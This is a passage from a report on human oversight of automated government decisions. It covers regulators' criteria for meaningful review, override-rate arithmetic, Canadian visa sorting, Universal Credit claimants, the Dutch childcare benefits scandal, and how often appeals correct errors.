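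The ICO's draft *What is ADM?* (2026) is unclear about simple calculators. It accepts that a system can fall under the rules without any AI or complex algorithm, but it also says that software makes no decision of its own when it only applies a rule a human has set, such as a list of payment cards a business will take. Software that divides a year's income by twelve and applies a formula from the statute could fit either description. The ICO's own example of an automated benefit decision involves profiling, so it is unclear whether the rules cover Nadia's 400, and the fixed rule was what went wrong in her case.

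Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to National Law Review.

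Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties the human role to the level of risk, which departments assess themselves using a questionnaire. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), the 2021 version required humans to intervene during the process and make the final decision for federal systems at the higher risk levels.

The British and EU data protection tests both give agencies a reason to present a superficial review as a meaningful one. If Nadia's caseworker counts as meaningfully involved, a British agency owes Nadia none of the Act's four safeguards for automated decisions, although she may have other rights of appeal. HMRC's staff suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand, but under the ICO's draft criteria that would count as meaningful involvement only if they had also looked at the claim and been free to let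 the payment continue.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, advises organisations in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to treat a system as if it were operating alone when staff lean heavily on its recommendations. This is practical guidance rather than an interpretation of the law, but following it would remove much of the benefit of adding a nominal reviewer.

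### Five conditions and the records that would prove them

The guidance from these regulators can be grouped into five conditions. An agency can easily produce a document that mentions each one, but it needs a different kind of record to show that the condition was met when someone decided a case.

| Condition | Weak evidence | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A policy allowing staff to override | Overrides that took effect, and tests showing that the software accepts every lawful outcome |
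| Information | A statement that staff can see the file | A log of what the screen displayed and which documents the reviewer opened |
| Time | An average handling time | Minutes spent on each case, alongside the length of its file |
| Competence | Attendance at a training course | Scores on test cases that include right and wrong outputs |
| Independence | A code of conduct | Targets, appraisals, and what happened to staff after they overrode the system |

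**Authority.** A reviewer may have formal authority but be unable to use it. The Dutch draft gives the example of a manager who can see that a monitoring system has linked a warning to the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change the entry. Other overseers have no formal authority at all. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

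Aged care in Australia raises the question of whether a reviewer should be able to override the software at all. An assessor interviews an older person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and software uses them to assign a level of support. According to reports cited in the Australian MP's 2026 policy paper, no human can override the result. A reasonable argument for this rule is that two people with the same answers get the same support whichever assessor interviews them, and a persuasive family can't talk an assessor into a higher level.

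This argument depends on how good the questions are, though. An assessor may notice that a man who says he can cook has only tinned soup in his kitchen, and the form may have no place to record that. Assessors who cannot override the result can only change it by adjusting the answers, as Polish counsellors did with their profiling tool. The system then records a false answer instead of the assessor's disagreement. Under the ICO's draft criteria, someone who only enters data is not meaningfully involved, however skilfully they interview. A government worried about favouritism could let assessors propose a different level, with reasons, and have a second person decide.

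**Information.** European regulators' guidelines require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which can include data the system didn't use. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens mentions an amount that looks fraudulent because of a misplaced comma, and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer with the original papers would spot either problem at once, but one who sees only the system's data would probably repeat its mistake.

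The order in which reviewers see information also matters, because people tend to hold on to the first thing they see. A risk score in red at the top of the screen suggests guilt before the reviewer has read the file. The Dutch regulator recommends a neutral display that explains what the score is based on. The EDPS would go further and have the software detect cases it can't handle. Its example is a benefits system that finds a conflict between the income a person declared and the income on record, alerts an official and hands over the case. Nadia's claim had this conflict and reached a caseworker, but with the 400 already on the screen and no mention of the division by twelve.

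**Time.** Suppose a reviewer has 140 cases and a working day of 420 minutes, or three minutes per case. That may be plenty for checking a date of birth. But if reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she could spend 280 minutes on 14 files and have just over a minute for each of the other 126. Reading all 140 properly would take 2,800 minutes, so the agency would need seven reviewers to finish in a day.

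An average of three minutes per file doesn't show whether a reviewer skimmed all 140 files or read 14 of them thoroughly. Under the ICO's draft, careful review of those 14 would not make the review of the other 126 meaningful. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to set a minimum time because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas. An agency could set its own minimum by timing reviewers on a sample of old cases before it fixes their workload.

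**Competence.** A reviewer needs to know both the subject and how the system behaves. The Dutch draft's questions for staff include which inputs matter most, how often the system is wrong, and which groups it tends to flag. In a case the draft cites, an Austrian administrative court ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its evaluators so that they don't accept the system's results uncritically.

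Expertise in the subject doesn't fully protect reviewers against a system's errors. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. If one person can't master both the subject and the software, the Dutch regulator suggests a team in which specialists in the system work alongside the people who decide the case. A national tax office can set up such a team more easily than a small town hall can.

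**Independence.** Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the system. In Poland, job centre staff had the legal power to change the profiles a tool produced, but a trainer who had helped to design the tool warned them not to "because the Ministry will check it", and said they would have to explain themselves.

An organisation's interest in the result can also put pressure on assessors. The Dutch draft gives the example of an insurance intermediary who tells assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A savings target might have a similar effect in a benefits office. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks assessors' work should be checked but mistakes should not be punished, and it admits that monitoring can itself make people less willing to question an algorithm. It would help to check accepted outputs as often as rejected ones, so that agreeing with the algorithm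 is no safer for assessors than disagreeing.

### Thirty overrides that make things worse

A reviewer could meet all five conditions and still make decisions worse. Most of the criteria above describe the reviewer's position, whereas the EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the decisions. An agency may not be able to judge whether its review does so from the override rate, even though the software probably records it already.

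Take 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers override 30, a rate of 3 percent. Only 10 of the 30 were wrong, so the reviewers correct 10 errors, leave 40 in place and turn 20 right outputs into wrong decisions. That makes 60 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed anything. In general:

wrong decisions after review = wrong outputs + overrides − 2 × overrides of wrong outputs

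Here that is 50 + 30 − 2 × 10 = 60. The same override rate is compatible with very different results.

| Overrides that hit a wrong output, of 30 | Errors left in place | Errors added | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which is hard to achieve when the software is usually correct. Because only 5 percent of outputs are wrong, reviewers who picked 30 cases at random would find one or two errors. The reviewers in the example found 10, far more than chance would predict, but they also overrode 20 correct outputs, so the agency would have fewer wrong decisions without them. Telling them to override more often would help only if the additional overrides were more accurate than the first 30.

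Counting errors also treats them as equally serious, which they seldom are. If each of the 10 corrections restored 400 a month to a claimant and each of the 20 new errors overpaid someone by 50, the reviewers corrected 4,000 a month in underpayments and caused 1,000 in overpayments. Many people would call that a good review. An agency has to decide which mistakes it most wants to prevent before it can judge its reviewers.

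To fill in a row of the table, the agency needs to know which outputs were wrong. A second team could check by redeciding a random sample of cases without seeing the output or the first decision. The sample must include accepted outputs, because an auditor who examined only the 30 overrides would find the 20 new errors but none of the 40 that the reviewers missed. Those 40 are about 4 percent of the 970 accepted outputs, so a random sample of 200 accepted outputs should contain about eight of them.

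Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens regards the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. It proposes a more direct test, in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading data or outputs and checks whether they object. The reviewers in the example catch 10 of 50 errors, or 20 percent, so on average they would catch four of 20 planted ones. A test this small is imprecise, because a score of four out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 6 and 44 percent. The test also needs some correct cases, because planted errors can't be used to measure how often reviewers overturn correct outputs. The agency would also have to make sure that no planted case affects a real claimant.

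Both methods work best where a right answer exists, as it does for Nadia's payment but not for a family's risk score.

### What US agencies report about their reviewers

Public records rarely contain this much detail. The 2024 US federal inventory included a question on whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and agencies answered "no" for more than 60 percent of entries, according to Das and colleagues. A "no" means that a person is involved somewhere between the output and its effect, but it doesn't show whether that person has three minutes to review the output or an hour. The 2025 form dropped the question, so the inventory no longer records even whether a person is involved.

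The 2025 form had a question on whether the agency had established sufficient, periodic training for the system's operators. Agencies reported established training for 18.1 percent of the high-impact uses in operation, or about 41 of 227. Most of those were at the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The Department of Justice described training as in progress for all its entries, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question blank for all of its own.

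The 18.1 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many operators have been trained, because there may be good courses that were not reported in the blank entries. It is better evidence of how few agencies were prepared to say publicly that the training existed. Even those agencies did not describe what operators learned about interpreting or overriding outputs.

Agencies can also change their descriptions of the reviewer's role without explanation. In 2024 Veterans Affairs compared a system called Nediser to a trainee radiologist who drafts reports for a senior doctor to check, so readers knew who did the checking and roughly how. In 2025 it wrote only that the system always requires a "human in the loop". Das and colleagues recommend that agencies report the conditions of oversight, such as when the review takes place, what evidence reviewers have, how much time and training they get,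 and whether they can reject an output.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks policymakers are wrong to rely on human oversight as a safeguard for government algorithms. He surveyed 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty of them, all enacted or proposed laws, restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means. Others stress that officials must keep their discretion, or require their involvement to be meaningful.

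According to Green, the vast majority of studies suggest that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that all of these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make it acceptable to use an algorithm that nobody should use. An agency can answer criticism of a biased or inaccurate tool by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person, who neither chose the tool nor had much chance of catching its mistakes.

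He proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the institution, and making it earlier, without banning algorithms or removing human reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that the tool is suitable and trustworthy and does not violate fundamental rights. It would need evidence that people can oversee the tool as planned and that the tool improves their decisions. The agency would publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. It could not use a tool that violated rights or was unreliable, even with a human reviewer.

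Regulators who still want human review accept much of this. The Dutch draft cites Green and warns that organisations can use human intervention as a band-aid on a process that is "already fundamentally broken". These regulators reply that people oversee algorithms badly because agencies ask them to do it under bad conditions, which agencies can change. Besides planting errors, the Dutch regulator suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the output, and mixing randomly chosen people in with those the system has flagged. Reviewers who know that some files were chosen at random can't assume that everyone in the pile has done something wrong.

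The trials give Green considerable support, although most of this evidence comes from made-up cases. Neither the Los Angeles caseworkers nor the Italian and German professionals reliably rejected bad advice, so anyone designing a safeguard should not assume that a person in the process will catch the errors.

But in the Colorado child protection trial, a risk score seems to have helped teams choose better, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that people can't work well with an algorithm. The teams worked under conditions close to those that the regulators recommend, with training, group discussion and information that the model lacked. The trial did not test which of these mattered, and no trial described so far has tested planted errors or randomly mixed files in a working office. The regulators' reply is plausible, but so far it is based more on reasoning than on test results.

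Institutional oversight can also fail. Britain's cross-government board approved the wider use of travel data without knowing that HMRC was dropping a safeguard, and US agencies often used stock sentences to justify their classifications. Green's written justifications could become just as formulaic unless someone with the power to refuse read them. A public review would also favour well-organised groups over benefit claimants, who have less time for consultations.

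Approval before launch can be premature even when everyone acts in good faith. A committee might well have approved Amsterdam's retrained fraud model based on its test results, before the pilot revealed new biases. An institutional check would therefore need to continue after approval and include the power to stop the system.

Green expects blame to fall on the official, whereas Albright suggests that a recommendation shields judges from it. Both could happen in the same case, with the agency blaming the reviewer and the reviewer blaming the software. The person affected would then find it hard to hold anyone responsible.

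Green and the regulators both want evidence on whether human oversight works, and they differ mainly over when an agency must have it. The current rules let an agency put a reviewer in place and start making decisions before it has that evidence, while Green would require the agency to show first that the oversight works. Green's approach seems the better default for decisions about someone's income or liberty, given how often reviewers in the trials missed errors, but it would be excessive for a tool that sorts the post.

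Whether to rely on a reviewer or an institution also depends on the kind of error. Nadia's caseworker could catch the error in her case because the employer's letter contained a fact that the software lacked. But a caseworker who reads one file at a time would have trouble noticing that the same division by twelve was reducing payments to seasonal workers across the country. To find and fix that error, someone would have to compare many cases and have the authority to change the code.

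## What affected people know and how they experience decisions

If the caseworker misses the error in Nadia's claim, Nadia is the next person who could catch it, but only if the agency tells her enough to notice it.

### What a decision letter tells people

A person may know up to four things about an ADM system:

- that it exists,
- that an agency used it on their case,
- what part it played in the decision,
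- why it produced its output.

A public register can show people only that an agency has a system. Notice means telling a person that the agency used the system and what part it played in the decision. Nadia most needs to know how the software calculated her benefit, because a letter saying only that it had done so would not reveal the division by twelve.

Mia Leslie of the Public Law Project reports in *Counsel* magazine that British public bodies do not usually tell people that a decision involved automation or what role it had. She wrote before the law changed in February 2026, but the new duty to tell people doesn't cover decisions in which an official properly considers an automated score. Lawyers therefore look for clues, such as staff guidance that refers to "flagged" cases without explaining who flags them, or an office that issues more decisions than its staff could plausibly make.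 A client can also request their own data, which may show whether officials used an automated tool.

A refusal letter can give reasons without mentioning software, as one Canadian case shows. A man applied for a visa to change planes in Canada during a layover of about four hours, and reported having C$1,500 for the stop. The letter cited the regulation that requires visitors to leave at the end of their stay, and called his finances "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". His friend posted this passage on Reddit and asked, "Is this not enough?" The passage gives an officer's ground for refusal but doesn't show whether, or how, software had sorted the application beforehand.

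### Canada's visa applicants

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from that post. It compares what Canada's immigration department publishes about one system with what applicants tell one another. The system sorts applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas from outside Canada. The official sources were the department's impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body. For the applicants' accounts, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts, about 5 percent of the total, in the three topics specific to visitor visas.

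According to the official documents, the system sorts applications by complexity and can approve eligibility for straightforward ones. It can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes every final decision without seeing the sorting rules or the system's analysis. The model is a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can follow. The peer reviewers praised its transparency but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

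Applicants on Reddit try to work out what an officer wants to see. They ask how much money to show in the bank, whether a US visa speeds things up, and whether to apply with their families or alone. Others reply with their own results. Das and colleagues call this an "epistemic asymmetry" because the department can interpret its model, but applicants have to guess at the criteria. The guesses can be poor. In a discussion of processing times that had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, one person wrongly concluded that their own wait should be half as long because the official figure was an average.

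Applicants also worry about differences between countries, which the researchers call jurisdictional asymmetry. An Afghan living in Kuwait listed his earlier trips and asked how large a bank balance he needed. The researchers' third theme is how waiting affects families and work. After her parents were refused visas for a summer visit, one woman became pregnant and wanted them with her for the birth in November, but she feared a second refusal would count against them later. The department's assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

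The contrast is real but not entirely fair to the department, because its assessment rates the sorting tool, while the woman was describing the consequences of the whole visa decision. Those would have been much the same if officers had sorted every file by hand. The researchers couldn't link any post to a case file, so they can't show that the tool delayed or harmed a particular applicant. People who were approved quickly also have little reason to post. These limits make the study weak evidence of the tool's effects on applicants, though it is still good evidence of what they don't understand.

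In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the department told New Canadian Media that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari said that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, had seen wording about risk indicators in only a handful of the thousands of files she had reviewed. She argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once a system has flagged it as high-risk. This conflicts with the department's account that officers never see the analysis, unless she means one of its other tools, and applicants can't tell which tool is involved. *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) reports that immigration lawyers started an organisation in February 2026 to monitor the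 department's tools.

The argument for the system is that it speeds up decisions, and delay does serious harm. *Canadian immigration has an AI problem*, published in Maclean's, describes temporary workers who lost jobs and access to health care because their permits expired before officials reached their applications for permanent residence. Das and colleagues point out that automatic approval mainly helps people with routine applications, who were already the most likely to succeed. Other applicants could still benefit if officers spend the time saved on complex files, but they may wait as long as before if the department cuts staff instead. Waiting times before and after the system's launch, broken down by complexity and nationality, would help to show which has happened.

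### Benefit claimants in Scotland

Interviews can reveal more than forum posts about an individual case because researchers can ask what happened next. *Universal Credit* (Bennett, Currie and Podoletz, 2024) draws on interviews with 44 people in Scotland who received Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Food banks, community centres and other charities helped find the participants, 20 of whom had disabilities. The researchers kept in touch with 25 of the 44 for six to twelve months, with updates every other week and a final interview.

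Universal Credit is a rule-based system that recalculates payments every month. Employers report wages to the tax authority, and the benefit software uses those reports to reduce the payment as earnings rise. Claimants see the result in an online account only five or six days before the money arrives. Hannah, who works part-time, said not knowing the amount made it "very difficult to manage life". Alex had £14.12 a month deducted under the heading of debts and loan repayments, and neither Alex nor a job centre employee could find out what it was for.

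These claimants know that a system exists and that it calculates their payments. They lack the fourth kind of knowledge, and not having it can cost them money. Fiona's employer paid her every four weeks, or 13 times a year, but Universal Credit has 12 monthly assessment periods, so about once a year two paydays fall in the same period. If each payment is £1,200, the software counts earnings of £2,400 for that month and may reduce the benefit to nothing, although the person's job and hours haven't changed. Fiona didn't know when this would happen or that she would have to cover her own rent that month. When she asked for help, staff sent her back to her online journal. "Could somebody please speak to me," she said. She ended up £600 behind on her rent, borrowed money and went to food banks.

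Correcting a mistake took about two months, and some mistakes were never corrected. The benefit of one claimant, Tess, fell sharply after an employer failed to report her wages one month and reported double the next. A benefits official then phoned to ask why her earnings had dropped, so she had to explain an error in the government's own data. She said her employer's mistakes had reduced her benefit three times. Claimants can't settle these disputes with a payslip, because the benefits department waits for the employer and the tax authority to correct their records.

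Some participants preferred the new system. Under the older tax credits, claimants estimated their own income, and many who guessed too low owed money at the end of the year. Pete thought the monthly calculation was "a great idea" because it reacted to his situation straight away. Mears (2024), in *You reap what you code*, also sees many potential benefits in digital administration and blames poor design for breaches of claimants' legal rights. The department could keep the system automated and still explain its decisions well, by showing the two paydays on Fiona's screen and warning her a month ahead. It could also give a named official the power to accept a payslip.

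The study can't show how common these problems are, partly because of where it recruited participants. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants have had a serious payment error, and 50 of those 100 visit a food bank, as do 90 of the other 900. A researcher who recruits at the food bank will find errors in 50 of 140 cases, or 36 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. The accounts are still good evidence of how an error affects someone and how staff respond.

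In another British study, Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa (2024) combined 11 interviews with 66 survey responses. Claimants told them that digital channels can worsen an imbalance of power when people are least able to cope with it. For the University of Bath's *Drowning Not Waving*, researchers interviewed 61 working claimants from 42 households every month. Monthly interviews make people less likely to forget or reinterpret a change in their income before they are asked about it.

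### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated many parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters and ordered them to repay large sums. It used a risk model that discriminated by nationality, but official inquiries place much of the responsibility on the law, the courts and the officials who applied the rules.

The problems began with a 2005 law. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), by the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, a parliamentary committee, reports that the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had recommended a hardship clause for cases in which the normal rules would be cruel. The cabinet refused, arguing that an office with so many payments to make had to work like a machine. Officials also took an "all-or-nothing" approach, under which a parent whose claim had a shortcoming could lose the benefit for a long period.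 The Council of State, which is also the highest court for such cases, accepted this approach until October 2019.

Suppose a benefit covers 80 percent of childcare costs, and a parent who received 8,000 for costs of 10,000 has proof of payment for only 9,500. A proportional rule would entitle her to 80 percent of 9,500, or 7,600, so she would owe 400. Under an all-or-nothing rule, she could owe the full 8,000. If software had applied the all-or-nothing rule, its perfect consistency would have made things worse.

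The committee also criticised the authority for acting against whole groups of parents, which risked including honest ones, and for the label "intent or gross negligence". Parents with that label could not get a personal repayment plan. Risk profiles were outside the committee's remit, so the report's focus on law and management doesn't show that the model was free of fault.

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, made public how the model worked. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the authority used the model every month on new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefits. It scored each claim from 0 to 1, and staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. The model was trained on thousands of earlier claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. For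 childcare claims, its inputs included income, whether the parent was single, and the distance from home to the nursery. Until October 2018, they also included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The reviewers didn't know a file's score or why the model had chosen it. This ought to reduce automation bias, since they can't defer to a score they haven't seen, but it also meant they couldn't tell parents why the authority had picked them. If a reviewer suspected a mistake, the parent got a request for documents. When the documents didn't arrive, or the authority failed to record them properly, it could wrongly reduce or stop the benefit. Because they had been selected, new applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment,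 which could put them in financial difficulty even if their claim was correct.

The benefits office later examined whether reviewers had treated childcare claims the model chose more harshly than others. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compares 600 of these claims with 600 that the office had checked because the benefit was large.

| | Chosen by the model | Chosen for a large benefit |
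|---|---|---|
| Staff requested documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Reply missing or incomplete | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Staff marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Office later recognised the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row leaves out 100 parents in each group whom the office had included because they were recognised victims. The office concluded that there was no sign that parents selected by the model were treated more harshly afterwards, though reviewers marked more of them for future checks. The missing reminders are a clear example of harm caused by the office's practices. By law, the office had to send a reminder and let the deadline pass before it stopped a benefit. In both groups, most parents who had not fully replied got no reminder, and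 under some procedures the office stopped the benefit on the day it sent the reminder.

This evidence is limited, partly because the office's own staff did the checking, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. The staff recorded which steps their colleagues had taken, but not whether the decisions were right. Because they sampled equal numbers of claims with each outcome, such as stopped, reduced or unchanged, from both groups, the sample can't show whether the model's cases ended in a stopped benefit more often. The comparison group had also been through a high-risk check, so the study doesn't show what would have happened to the same parents if nobody had selected them.

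A model that selects one group more often can harm that group more, even if reviewers treat every selected file alike. A parent's chance of harm is the chance of selection multiplied by the chance of harm once selected. If the authority selects 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, and checks harm 30 percent of those selected in each group, the rates of harm are 0.6 and 0.3 percent. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' finding that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as those of Dutch descent to face supervisory action. That figure covers the authority's checks in general, of which the model was one part.

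A second parliamentary inquiry, by the committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, found fault with all three branches of government in *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). Laws removed the distinction between mistakes and fraud, budget cuts gave agencies a reason to look for more fraud, and courts ignored consequences they knew about. Agencies also violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment when they used risk scores and shared data. One person whom a court later cleared told the inquiry about being "ashamed of the situation I was in" and still hiding it from most people they knew.

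DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the authority ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. In all, courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. Some of these families may have had other serious problems, so the total can't be used to tell how many children would have stayed at home without the affair. An official commission concluded in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) that many of the removals had been avoidable and that children were left with mental health problems and a fear of government, according to an MP's summary in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

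### Opinions about imagined systems

Surveys and experiments on perceived fairness usually ask people about a system they have never dealt with. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked people to imagine that an AI system processed every welfare application in their country. The description said the system applied the rules consistently, eliminated human bias, caught more fraud and saved money for benefits. One version added that a supervisor officially approved each decision, but the remaining staff had far too many to check. Comparing answers across versions shows how a particular fact, such as the loss of human oversight, changes opinions.

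The participants are in a very different position from a claimant. They know that the AI handles every case and what the human does, which British and Canadian letters seldom reveal. The researchers have also told them that the system is unbiased. Fiona had no such assurance, and she had rent to pay. Someone may well agree in the abstract that software should apply rules consistently and still be furious when it counts two paydays in one month.

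The word "fair" can also refer to different things. A Dutch parent might think it reasonable for a computer to choose which claims to check, but outrageous to lose a year's benefit over one missing receipt. A survey question about "the use of AI" wouldn't separate these two opinions, and much of the harm in the Dutch case came from losing benefits in this way.

Even a representative survey mostly measures the views of people the system doesn't affect. If 5 percent of respondents claim a benefit, and 20 percent of those claimants but 80 percent of other respondents think its software is fair, the overall figure is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 80 = 77 percent. A minister could quote that figure accurately and still mislead people about what claimants think.

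The public's opinion still matters for some decisions, such as what information governments should publish. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, by BritainThinks, describes a deliberative exercise that British officials commissioned on that question. To learn what a notice does for claimants, an agency could run an experiment with real letters. Half of the people in Nadia's position would receive the usual letter, and half would receive one that showed the yearly total and the division by twelve. The agency could then count how many in each group reported the mistake.

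### Who is missing from the research

Researchers often find affected people online, which excludes many of those with the greatest difficulties. For the US study *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), researchers used a Reddit forum, an online questionnaire and email to recruit ten people who had applied for or received food benefits, then interviewed them on Zoom. All ten had been rejected at least once, and nine had a university or professional degree. They may explain the system's faults very clearly, but someone who can't fill in an online form would not have been interviewed. For *Qualitative research with Universal Credit telephone claimants* (2023), the British government interviewed 30 telephone claimants, a group that such methods miss.

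Some studies question officials rather than the people affected. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), researchers asked policymakers how they match people to housing and whether AI might improve the matching. Policymakers can explain constraints such as a shortage of homes, but they can't report what it is like to answer intimate questions for a score and then hear nothing for months.

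People who gave up before finishing an application are even harder to find, because an agency may have no record of them. People who don't know that a system affected them are also harder to find. If Nadia had concluded that 400 was what the law allowed, she would have had no reason to answer an advertisement for victims of a faulty calculation. People whom a system served quickly and correctly may be just as unaware of it, so studies that ask for volunteers can miss benefits as well as harms.

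An agency could help fill these gaps by drawing a random sample of people from its case records, including those it approved immediately, and offering them interviews in several languages, by phone or in person. Independent researchers would have to conduct the interviews, since few claimants will speak freely to the office that pays them. With participants' consent, the researchers could compare each account with the agency's log of the systems it used. This would show which of the four kinds of knowledge people had, and how often they mistook an official's decision for one made by software, or the reverse.

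## How people challenge decisions and what appeal figures show

If Nadia works out that her payment is wrong, she can ask the agency to correct its data, request an internal review, appeal to a tribunal, complain to an ombudsman or regulator, or go to court. Countries give these bodies different powers and deadlines, but the routes broadly compare like this:

| Route | What it can examine | What the challenger must know first |
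|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | Facts the agency holds about the person | Which fact is wrong |
| Internal review | The person's case, normally under the agency's existing rules | That the decision may be wrong, and the deadline |
| Tribunal | The person's case, including whether the rule applied to it follows the statute | Which facts or law the agency got wrong |
| Ombudsman or regulator | One complaint or a whole programme | What happened to them |
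| Court | Whether a decision, a rule or a whole programme is lawful | How the system works, in enough detail to identify a legal error |

The easiest way to challenge a decision is to correct the data behind it, and data protection law in Britain and the EU gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. This right would probably not help Nadia, because her tax record correctly shows 12,000 for the year. The mistake was dividing that figure by twelve. She could argue that the resulting income of 1,000 a month is inaccurate, but the agency could reply that it is an accurate average.

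An internal reviewer can consider evidence such as a letter from an employer, but normally applies the agency's own rules. A tribunal is independent and can check whether those rules comply with the statute. In Britain, the Law Commission notes that appeals often succeed in some areas. But a successful appeal can leave the software unchanged. Australian tribunals repeatedly ruled against debts raised under Robodebt, and the scheme continued.

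A claimant only has to tell an ombudsman what happened, and the ombudsman can then ask for files the claimant would never see. Australia's ombudsman did this and traced the unlawful cancellations to a law that nobody had built into the software. But ombudsmen can generally recommend changes but not order them. Data protection regulators can compel organisations to act, though they may seldom do so. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to combat the code*, reports that Britain's Information Commissioner issued no enforcement notices, nine reprimands and two fines under data protection law in 2024/25, while the German and Spanish regulators each issued over 200 fines. Those totals cover private companies as well as government.

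Courts can strike down a rule or a whole programme, but they are the most expensive route. English judges are also more willing to examine how an agency reached a decision than whether the result was sensible. Two challenges to Universal Credit show how little room there is to argue that a result was unreasonable. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally by not adjusting the benefit for people whose monthly paydays sometimes fell twice in one assessment period. A year later it rejected a challenge by a woman who lost money under the benefit cap because her employer paid her every four weeks. In that case, *Pantellerisco*, the judges referred to the "extraordinary complexity of designing a system such as universal credit".

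Data protection law has not helped British claimants in court so far. Sinclair found no UK decision in which anyone had successfully relied on the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, or on the right to information about its logic. If an agency states that a human was meaningfully involved, the claimant has almost no way to disprove it. The rights that replaced the old article in February 2026 have the same limit. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, therefore relies instead on the Tameside duty, a rule of English public law that requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts. Nadia's lawyer could use this rule against the caseworker who accepted the 400 without reading the employer's letter, and would not have to prove anything about the software.

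Agencies have also argued that courts cannot review errors made by a computer. In the 2026 New Zealand case *Yorston v Attorney-General*, an automated system had produced a criminal history report with errors in it. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument, according to *Automation under review*, a note on the case by the law firm Simpson Grierson.

### Why a 60 percent success rate can mean a 6 percent correction rate

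Suppose a system produces 10,000 wrong decisions in a year. Of the people affected, 4,000 suspect an error, 1,000 of those ask for a review, and 600 win. The success rate is 60 percent, but the agency has corrected only 6 percent of its errors:

share of errors corrected = share who suspect × share of those who seek review × share of those who win

In this example, the share of errors corrected is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.06. If reviewers caught every error brought to them, corrections would rise from 600 to 1,000. If clearer letters led 8,000 people to suspect an error, and the same proportions sought review and won, corrections would rise to 1,200. The agency would therefore correct more errors by doubling the number of people who suspect one than by making its reviewers perfect.

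Two agencies with very different error rates can publish identical figures. A minister would therefore be wrong to cite the 1,000 reviews as proof that the system rarely makes mistakes, as would a critic who cited the 60 percent as proof that it usually does.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviews sought over wrong decisions | 1,000 | 600 |
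| Reviews sought over correct decisions | 0 | 400 |
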